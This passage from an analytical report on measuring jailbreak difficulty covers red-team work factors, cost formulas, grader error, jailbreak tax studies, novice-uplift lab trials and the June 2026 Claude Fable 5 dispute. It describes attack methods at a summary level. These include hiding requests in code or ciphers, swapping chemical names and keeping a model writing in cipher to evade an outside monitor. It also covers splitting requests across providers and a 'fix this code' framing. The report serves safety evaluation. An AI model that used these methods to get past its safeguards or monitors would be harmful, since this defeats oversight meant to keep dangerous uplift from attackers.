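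Attackers can also combine partial jailbreaks. Under the stricter standard, no single report answered more than five questions, but one participant reached six by combining reports. Two people in the public demonstration got all eight answers without a universal jailbreak. They got the same answers that a universal jailbreak would have given them, although other people can't reuse their methods as easily.

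### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues later reported partial breaks as their own category. They define a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Six of eight is 75%, so such an attack would meet Timm and colleagues' threshold for a universal jailbreak. It would also meet Cunningham and colleagues' own definition of one, which requires answers to only a majority of the questions, but they separately report the attacks that got answers to all eight.

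The researchers first attacked the older design, in which separate classifiers read the prompt and the answer. Attackers had learned to scatter pieces of a forbidden question through computer code, or to have the model replace chemical names with harmless words. The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could not determine what the harmless words stood for. The new design uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce computation, a later version sends only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. The final version uses a small probe of the main model's internal activity for the first check.

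| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Testers reported that the four complete breaks of the older design took 27 hours on average. The one complete break of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The count of zero for the two-stage version covers only participants in the prize program. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

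The final version refused only 0.05% of production traffic and needed 3.5% of the older design's computation. It may also be harder to break, but the counts of breaks are too small to be sure. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. They would produce no complete breaks about 32% of the time. The result fits a stronger defense, but luck could also explain it. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes between tests.

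The single vulnerability in the final version has two work factors. The person who found it needed 30 hours, while all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure describes one tester, singled out after the fact for having succeeded. Someone hiring similar testers to find one such attack would need a number of hours closer to the larger figure, though one success is too few for a reliable average.

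### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to break a system's safeguards. It tested safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. One expert broke the first system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

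The Institute says both attacks achieved a high rate of compliance with harmful requests and performed about equally well, so the event was similar in both tests. It gives neither the number of requests nor an exact threshold. It cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a beginner could use it. Elsewhere in the report, it says its universal jailbreaks reliably extract information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

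In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". The 10-minute figure, for example, leaves out the work of discovering the public attack. Expert time also varies with the type of request, and Davies says that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A 40-fold rise between two systems in one heavily defended domain therefore does not show that jailbreaks in general have become 40 times harder. The Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

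Its experts may also have better access than ordinary attackers. OpenAI says that for tests of its biological safeguards it gave the Institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It says it also switched off certain protections during testing. Such access makes weaknesses quicker to find, so the hours the experts spend don't translate directly into the hours an outsider would need. An outsider would lack the access and, in most cases, the skill.

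In 2026 the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that success meant the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version.

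OpenAI reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 GPU. This figure measures the defender's effort and is not a work factor, since an attacker might need less or more time to find a gap. According to Penligent, a security company's blog that cites OpenAI's documentation, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks reported before release.

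### A price in dollars

Timm and colleagues estimate the work factor in money. They collected 67 techniques, such as giving the model a persona or hiding the request in an encoding, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. In July 2026 they tried all 1,500 on four companies' leading models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

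Candidate jailbreaks went through three stages of testing because running every one on every request would have taken too many resources. A candidate first had to succeed on 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on 12 of 24 others. Those that passed both stages were run on all 72 requests in the domain and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least 54, or 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates |
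|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A candidate counts here if it was universal in at least one domain. Timm and colleagues use the random candidates' results to estimate what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak in a given domain. Their imagined attacker tries candidates one at a time, screens each on 8 requests, and uses a total of 103 requests to confirm each one that passes. The 103 figure appears only in this calculation, and the researchers' final test used 72 requests.

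If c is the average price of one attempt, s the share of candidates that pass the screen, V the number of candidates, W the number expected to pass both tests and D a correction for near-duplicates, the cost is

c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (V / W) · D

In an invented example, an attempt costs 2 cents, 20% of the candidates pass the screen, 50 out of 1,000 would pass both tests, and D is 1.5. The attacker makes 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts per candidate on average. Finding one that passes both tests takes 1,000 / 50 = 20 candidates, and multiplying by D raises this to 30. The total is 27 × 30 = 810 attempts, which cost $16.20.

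The correction D is questionable because it makes the estimate too high for an attacker who draws candidates at random. That attacker needs the same number of draws on average whether or not the 50 good candidates resemble each other. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variants of one trick expose a model less than ten independent tricks do, which is sensible if the provider can block the trick and all its variants at once.

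Their estimates for this attacker are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

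These figures cover the cost of using the models, but not labor or the cost of building the toolkit. The Institute's figures include experts' hours but leave out their computing costs.

### Three prices for one model

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives two other prices for Grok 4.5, $58 overall and $24 for cyber. All three can be right because they answer different questions:

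- **$58** is what Timm and colleagues spent on the random search against Grok 4.5, divided by the 63 jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.
- **$24** is the same kind of average for the cyber domain alone. It can be lower than the overall figure because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts once in each domain but only once overall.
- **$102** is the modeled cost for an attacker who wants one confirmed jailbreak in chemistry and stops there.

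Timm and colleagues required an attack to succeed in only one domain, and they found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The launch statement is therefore wrong to say that $58 bought an attack that worked across every domain tested.

The ranking of domains also depends on the method. The launch statement calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest domain, based on the $24 average. In the modeled costs, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains with any findings. The cost model discounts near-duplicates and candidates that barely reach the threshold, which may explain the difference.

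### What "over $14,200" means

When no candidate is universal, W is zero and the formula's result is infinite. Timm and colleagues replace W with about 3, using the same reasoning as for the contest with no successes in 3,000 hours. If universal jailbreaks made up 0.3% of the pool, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. So if a sample of that size contains none, we can be 95% confident that the share is below 0.3% and that an attacker would need to try more than about 330 candidates on average.

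They interpret the result as 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This slightly overstates the result, because the calculation gives a lower bound only on the average cost. If 0.3% of candidates work, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100.

More importantly, the limit applies only to random search through this pool of techniques. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models. The Institute reportedly found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its release. These don't contradict the FAR.AI result, because the Institute's experts weren't drawing from this pool and OpenAI had fixed those attacks by launch.

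The paper also gives the same $14,200 for all twelve combinations without a universal jailbreak, although the models' prices differ. So the figure can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is safer in biology than Grok 4.5.

### How the judge changes the threshold

In FAR.AI's tests, an answer counted as a success only if all three automated graders approved it. Timm and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. Because they missed so many, a jailbreak needs a true success rate well above 75% to score 75%.

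The earlier formula for a judge's errors gives the true success rate needed for a measured rate of 75%. In cyber, where the graders missed 11.4% of successes and passed no failures, it is about 85%. In chemistry, where they missed 19.0% of successes and passed 7.6% of failures, it is about 92%. In biology, they missed a third of successes, so a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and usually fail the test.

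This could explain at most part of why Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology. The same graders found ten universal jailbreaks among the expert candidates for the previous version, Grok 4.3. The average error rates would also make success in the explosives domain nearly impossible, yet Grok 4.5 had universal jailbreaks there. The graders probably miss fewer successes when a jailbreak produces very complete answers. The biology rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 real successes.

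Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks and argue that this does not affect the comparison between models. Comparisons between domains are less reliable, but the argument is plausible for models tested in the same domain, since the graders' error rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the two models with enough successes to compare.

### Having a jailbreak and proving that it works

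Timm and colleagues report that their estimated cost falls as they raise the universality threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. This appears to contradict the ordering rule, because a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests also works on 60% of them.

The explanation lies in the confirmation test. They chose its size so that it would wrongly accept a jailbreak with a success rate of exactly τ at most 5% of the time, and accept one that is better by a margin δ at least 80% of the time. With δ = 0.10, the number of requests needed is approximately

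K = ((1.645 · √(τ(1 − τ)) + 0.842 · √((τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ))) / δ)²

rounded up. For τ = 0.75, the two terms in the numerator are 0.712 and 0.301. Their sum divided by 0.10 is 10.13, and its square is 102.6, which gives 103 requests. Other thresholds give:

| Threshold τ | Requests needed for confirmation |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 103 |
| 0.85 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 25 |

Results vary most from one sample to the next when the success rate is near 50%, and hardly at all when it is near 100%. It therefore takes fewer requests to tell 85% from 95% than 60% from 70%. A higher threshold also means that fewer candidates pass, which should increase the work of finding one. But the formula treats any candidate with a measured success rate above 90% as if it always worked, so the best candidates pass at every threshold. In these tests, raising the threshold reduced the work of confirming candidates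 by more than it increased the work of finding them.

The ordering rule still holds for the least work needed to *have* a jailbreak. The falling figure measures the work of finding one and then putting it through a particular test. That test isn't the most efficient way to prove that a jailbreak works, either. Suppose an attacker has a jailbreak that works on 95% of requests and only wants to show that it works on more than 60%. Ten requests, instead of 142, are enough if at least nine succeed, because a jailbreak with a true rate of 60% has less than a 5% chance of doing that well. The 95% jailbreak has a 91% chance of passing this shorter test.

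The formula is also inconsistent about how many successes confirm a jailbreak. To keep wrong acceptances at 5%, a test with 103 requests would need a pass mark of about 85 successes. The cost calculation counts 78 as a pass, which a jailbreak with a success rate of exactly 75% would reach nearly half the time.

Much of the estimated cost depends on how the attacker tests candidates, even when the model and the jailbreaks are the same. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for an attacker who skips the screen and runs the full confirmation on every candidate. For Grok 4.5 in chemistry, this raises it from $102 to $719. For the median domain, the cost is $122 with a screen of 3 requests, $164 with 8 and $323 with 30.

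Of the 810 attempts in the invented example, 240 go to screening and 570 to confirmation. The attacker has a working jailbreak as soon as they draw the right candidate, before running either test on it. Someone who needs answers to five questions could ask them without ever learning whether the method works on 75% of the domain, but a researcher who reports a universal jailbreak has to show that it does. A report should therefore state separately how much work went into finding the method and how much into confirming it.

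Checking answers could cost a real attacker much less or much more than in this calculation. FAR.AI's graders have a rubric for every request, which the researchers prepared with the help of a jailbroken model, and the formula includes only the price of the attempts. An expert may recognize a good answer at a glance, but a beginner with no rubric may be unable to tell 103 correct answers from 103 wrong ones without testing them in a laboratory.

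## Reliable harmful uplift

Developers try to prevent universal jailbreaks because they expect them to help people do serious harm. Uplift measures that help directly, as the increase in a person's ability to do harm with the model compared with what they could do without it. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs uplift studies, quotes a RAND-led paper that defines them as measuring AI's effect on human performance "relative to a status quo". Advantage in cryptography likewise leaves out whatever the attacker could achieve anyway.

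As a break event, uplift means that a given kind of person completes a given harmful task more often, sooner or more cheaply with the model than with the other means available. Let p₁ be the probability that such a person finishes the task with the model, within a fixed time and budget, and p₀ the probability with the best alternative. A claim of reliable uplift then needs two thresholds:

p₁ / p₀ ≥ g and p₁ ≥ r

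Here g is the size of the gain and r is the reliability. A model that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% provides a tenfold gain, but nearly everyone who tries still fails. If a model raises the chance from 80% to 88%, most people succeed, but most of them would have succeeded without it.

### Person, task and alternative

The thresholds mean little until a claim also names the person, the task and the alternative. Three recent studies made different choices:

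- Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had beginners do practical work in a laboratory, with or without language models.
- Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, for up to 13 hours each.
- Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and graders scored it against a list of 14 requirements.

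Uplift varied greatly by task. Zhang and colleagues found that models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, while Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completed laboratory work. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, people without training in biology often lack skill more than knowledge.

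The alternative a model is compared with matters just as much. In the first two studies, it was the internet without language models. Reflection compared its model Beam with another model, Kimi K3, to learn how much risk releasing Beam would add. People using Beam scored lower than people using Kimi K3, so Beam gave no uplift over Kimi K3 in that small sample. This does not show whether Beam gives uplift over the internet.

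One of Zhang and colleagues' tests also shows how access to other sources affects the benefit of using a model. For a long virology problem, they gave both groups the published paper that described the underlying method. The group without models scored 0.582 and the group with models 0.534, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper already provided most of what the models could have contributed, though they report errors in how they ran this test.

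*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such research, notes that the gain may depend on how much the user already knows. An expert needs basic instructions less but is better at asking precise questions and noticing mistakes.

The size of the gain can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues say that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). If accuracy starts at 5%, the odds are 0.053. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%, which is 3.6 times as high. If accuracy starts at 50%, the same odds ratio raises it to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

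Deciding how large a gain would be dangerous takes a separate judgment. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold gain in a future laboratory study with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Twenty correct answers in a row

A universal jailbreak gets detailed answers to most requests in a domain, but the answers may be wrong. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each of which needs a correct answer, and the attacker cannot check the answers. As in Sharma and colleagues' model of a multi-step process, the chances of success at each step multiply. The attacker then finishes the task 12% of the time if 90% of the answers are correct, and 0.3% of the time if 75% are.

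Retries and checks change this a great deal:

| What the attacker does at each step | 90% correct | 75% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the first answer | 12% | 0.3% |
| Asks three times and uses the answer that at least two agree on | 57% | 3% |
| Checks each answer and asks once more if it is wrong | 82% | 28% |
| Checks each answer and asks up to twice more | 98% | 73% |

In the second row, the attacker needs no knowledge of the subject, but a step counts as failed unless at least two of the three answers are correct. The last two rows are for an attacker who always recognizes a wrong answer.

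Someone who cannot recognize a wrong answer may discover it only when the work fails. Suppose the attacker keeps trying until the task succeeds, and has to repeat everything since the last successful check whenever a check fails. The average number of steps carried out is then:

| When the attacker can check | 90% correct | 75% correct |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 22 | 27 |
| After every five steps | 34 | 84 |
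| Only at the end | 165 | 6,300 |

At 75% accuracy, an attacker who can check only at the end carries out over 200 times as many steps as one who can check each answer. In a laboratory, a step may take days and use up materials, so the extra steps can take far more time and money than getting past the safeguards.

The figures in both tables hold only if each retry gives the model a new chance to be right. If it always gets the same two of the 20 questions wrong, it is still 90% accurate, but retrying will never finish the task. Checking the answers would at least show the attacker which two to look for elsewhere. Real tasks can also be easier than these calculations suggest, since some mistakes do no damage and some steps have several correct answers.

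Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that beginners are poor at spotting mistakes. When participants with models said they were 100% confident in an answer, their average score was only about 0.45. Most tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models gave conflicting answers.

This affects what a safeguard should do when it detects a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues write that refusals are often less effective than plausible but wrong answers, because an attacker who is refused knows to try something else. In the example, the attacker notices a refusal at once, as in the top row of the second table, but may not notice a convincing wrong answer until the end. A safeguard that gives wrong answers on purpose would also mislead any legitimate researcher it mistook for an attacker.

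### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, for example by forcing it to write in code or by burying the question in a story. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax* and worked out how to measure it. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, because judging real weapon instructions takes expertise and measuring the loss requires knowing how well the model would have done without safeguards.

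They did this in three ways. They instructed models not to answer questions on biology or mathematics, trained them to refuse such questions, or reworded arithmetic problems so that they seemed to be about bombs or drug trafficking. They then applied eight attacks and calculated

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions the unrestricted model answers correctly, and J is the share of correct answers among the questions the jailbroken model answers at all. Leaving out refusals keeps the tax separate from the attack success rate.

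Attacks reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. The largest losses came from attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt, such as PAIR. The open model LLaMA 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems, and PAIR reduced that score by as much as 91%, to about 8%. Retraining the model, or showing it many examples of answered questions, reduced its accuracy only slightly.

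Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack got answers and how good those answers were. On the reworded arithmetic, PAIR and a similar attack got Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the time, but attacks on this model reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. More capable models were no better protected from this loss in accuracy, which for most attacks was about as large on the 405-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 as on the 8-billion-parameter version.

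Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, came to the opposite conclusion about capability. The team, at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when set to think as long as possible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without a jailbreak and on average with one, with the relative loss in brackets:

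| Question set | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2 → 55.1 (33%) | 89.9 → 87.8 (2%) |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5 (30%) | 66.7 → 66.7 (0%) |
| VCT Text (virology problems) | 47.9 → 32.7 (32%) | 71.9 → 67.4 (6%) |
| CloningScenarios (assembling DNA) | 57.6 → 39.7 (31%) | 97.0 → 73.2 (25%) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 39.1 (39%) | 92.4 → 87.3 (6%) |

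Opus 4.6 lost a quarter of its accuracy on DNA assembly but little on the other four sets. Without the maximum thinking time, its average loss comes to 11.4%. Across all models, accuracy tended to fall more on tasks that required more reasoning than on tasks that required only recall, although Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five sets to compare.

Even a small loss of accuracy matters if the attacker cannot check the answers. If a jailbreak reduces the model's accuracy by a fraction t at every step, the chance of finishing 20 steps is multiplied by (1 − t)²⁰. A 7.7% loss divides that chance by about five, and a 33.1% loss divides it by about 3,000.

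### Why the two studies disagree

The studies hardly overlap in the models they tested. Nikolić and colleagues tested LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Zhu and colleagues tested much newer models. The finding that capability does not help comes from different sizes of one LLaMA generation, while the finding that it does help comes from successive Claude models.

The two studies also used different attacks. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks are ciphers, which disguise the request as emoji, chess moves or the like. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5, so much of the improvement comes from better decoding. The attacks with the largest losses in the earlier study use a second model to rewrite the question, and none of the 28 jailbreaks does this. Rewriting can distort the question, although Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave it intact.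 Neither study measured PAIR's effect on Opus 4.6.

Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of phrasing each prompt, such as asking the model to decode the text before answering, and counted only the best result. This gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker would get.

The largest losses in the earlier study were in mathematics, where a model that loses track of the problem almost never guesses the right number. With four answer options, random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, so a model that normally scores 89.9% could lose at most about 72% of that score by guessing. Zhu and colleagues also provided the options in plain text in at least some of their tests, so a model that failed to decode the question could still pick a likely answer. When an attacker asks for instructions, the model has no list of options to choose from.

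For a work factor, the average accuracy loss across 28 jailbreaks matters less than the best jailbreak that gets past the safeguards. Zhu and colleagues single out Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to place before the question. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy. Some complex ciphers also got past the classifiers more than half the time, but they reduced accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks would not have worked on the protected models, so their effect on accuracy is irrelevant to an attacker.

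The 2% comes from harmless questions and the 92% to 100% from harmful ones, and Zhu and colleagues assume the loss would be the same on both. They advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks make a model less capable. That seems right for single questions, since one attack that barely reduces capability is enough to disprove that assumption.

The effect of jailbreaks on performance is less clear for longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training work through 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating parts to other copies of itself. They used nine jailbreaks and tried to keep the model writing in cipher throughout, because an outside monitor would flag plain text. The average performance loss was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. On the longer tasks, the loss ranged from 1.7% for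 a simple letter-substitution cipher to 75.6% for an attack that hides the request in a long series of examples.

The figure could be too high or too low. With every cipher, the model reverted to plain text in at least a quarter of its turns on average, and its performance might have dropped further if it had stayed in cipher. A more skillful attacker might also adapt the jailbreaks better. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of Boundary Point Jailbreaking's poor result in this test to the wording that accompanied it, which an attacker could change.

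Neither study measures uplift, because both compare the jailbroken model with the same model unrestricted rather than with the attacker's alternatives. Suppose a person gets 30% of answers right with the internet and would get 90% right with an unrestricted model. A jailbreak with a tax of one third would lower the 90% to 60%, still twice the score with the internet. Even a jailbreak with no tax gives no uplift if the person could have found the same answers online.

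### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested uplift directly. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' practical experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory near Boston. They got safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used models.

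Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a laboratory virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. The main success event was completing three of them: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial gave participants much of what an attacker would need a jailbreak to get.

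| Event | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main event is far too small to be meaningful. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants but met it among those who attended regularly. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. More people succeeded with models than without at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Whether the models gave uplift therefore depends on whether the event is defined as finishing the whole sequence, finishing one task, or finishing that task sooner.

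Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model after the trial to combine the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, although the estimated probability of a positive effect is 85.5%.

One can also express the main result as a work factor, in scheduled hours per person who completed all three tasks. The 77 people with models had about 12,000 hours between them and four successes, or 3,000 hours per success. The internet group had five successes, or about 2,400 hours per success. With so few successes, the order could easily have been reversed, but both figures are far larger than the seven hours the UK AI Security Institute's expert took to develop a universal jailbreak. Although the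 hours are not equivalent, because that expert had years of relevant skill, they suggest that for a beginner, getting past the safeguards may be a small part of the total work.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial would have detected a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about as much as these figures support.

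### What the trial cannot show about later models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to a model never showed it a picture of their work. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Its most important limit is that the models date from mid-2025, and better models might help more. Joe Torres, a co-author, told the Hindustan Times, for *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". These errors may partly explain why the gain was small, which was commonly attributed to text being unable to teach manual skill.

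Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks to see where they had failed. The DNA task began with choosing components and a method, which people could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as getting the right materials. Only 12 of those 56 then succeeded, which suggested a lack of manual skill. But many had also requested wrong components and used them.

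On their final attempts, only 33 people used the right components, and 29 of them also used the right method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate in the practical part was 41%, instead of 21% (12 out of 56). If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work.

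Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. This makes greater uplift plausible, but they only reanalyzed an old trial, and nobody can tell from its transcripts how many people would have succeeded with better advice.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group with a researcher among the trial's authors. Developers release new models much faster than that, so a laboratory trial will usually describe models that people have already stopped using.

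### Uplift without a jailbreak

An attacker can also gain from answers that no safeguard should block, because much of the work in a harmful project is the same as in a legitimate one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models helped most clearly with growing cells, which is routine work in biology laboratories. A provider that refused to discuss it would be useless to biologists.

Suppose that safeguards block all help with 3 of a project's 20 steps, and that the model raises the attacker's chance of success at each of the other 17 from 80% to 95%. A beginner who has a 50% chance at each blocked step would finish with probability

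- 0.80¹⁷ × 0.50³ = 0.3% without the model
- 0.95¹⁷ × 0.50³ = 5.2% with it

The model makes the beginner about 19 times as likely to succeed, yet a judge who read its answers one by one would find no break. The beginner would still usually fail, so the gain is large but not reliable. An expert with a 95% chance of completing each blocked step gets the same 19-fold gain, from 1.9% to 36%. These figures are invented, but they show that safeguards that cover only the most dangerous steps can leave most of the uplift in place, especially for someone who already knows how to do those steps.

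Attackers may also split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless and combine the answers themselves. They can send the parts to different models, so that no single provider sees the whole request. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies of one model at a time overlook this possibility. Such splitting fits the definition of a jailbreak if the combined answers contain help that the safeguards should have blocked, but not if they contain only ordinary help.

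Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty overcoming safeguards, and concluded that current safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. But the participants were answering biology test questions, and a model may have been right to answer many of them. If so, the safeguards did not fail, and the participants gained a great deal from permitted answers.

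Neither a universal jailbreak nor reliable uplift therefore implies the other. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can get no uplift because the answers contain mistakes they cannot spot, they could have done as well using the internet, or they cannot carry out the instructions. An attacker can also get uplift without a jailbreak. A work factor of seven hours for a universal jailbreak is thus neither a minimum nor a maximum for the work factor for reliable uplift in general. It is a minimum only for attackers who need blocked help with most of the domain and cannot get it elsewhere.

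## Grading jailbreaks by severity: the Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a bypass of one model's safeguards was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. They had no shared definition of a break, and Anthropic later proposed grading jailbreaks by severity.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as a restricted version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. Fable 5 had classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The researchers had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the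 Amazon team presented a security-testing exercise as a request to repair code, reportedly using just the prompt "fix this code".

When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including those living in the United States. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates these export controls to June 12 and says they also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. CNAS says the government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model.

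On June 30, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was returning. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently verified this result. The figure covers only that technique, and an attacker who can retry many times might still get through.

### What each side counted as a break

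During the suspension, Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. The administration called it a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", which describes the source but not what an attacker could do with the technique. The administration's response suggests that it counted any credible bypass that produced useful attack information as a break, while Anthropic stressed that the bypass was not universal. Both could be right about the facts, because getting one harmful answer is a weaker result than finding a universal jailbreak.

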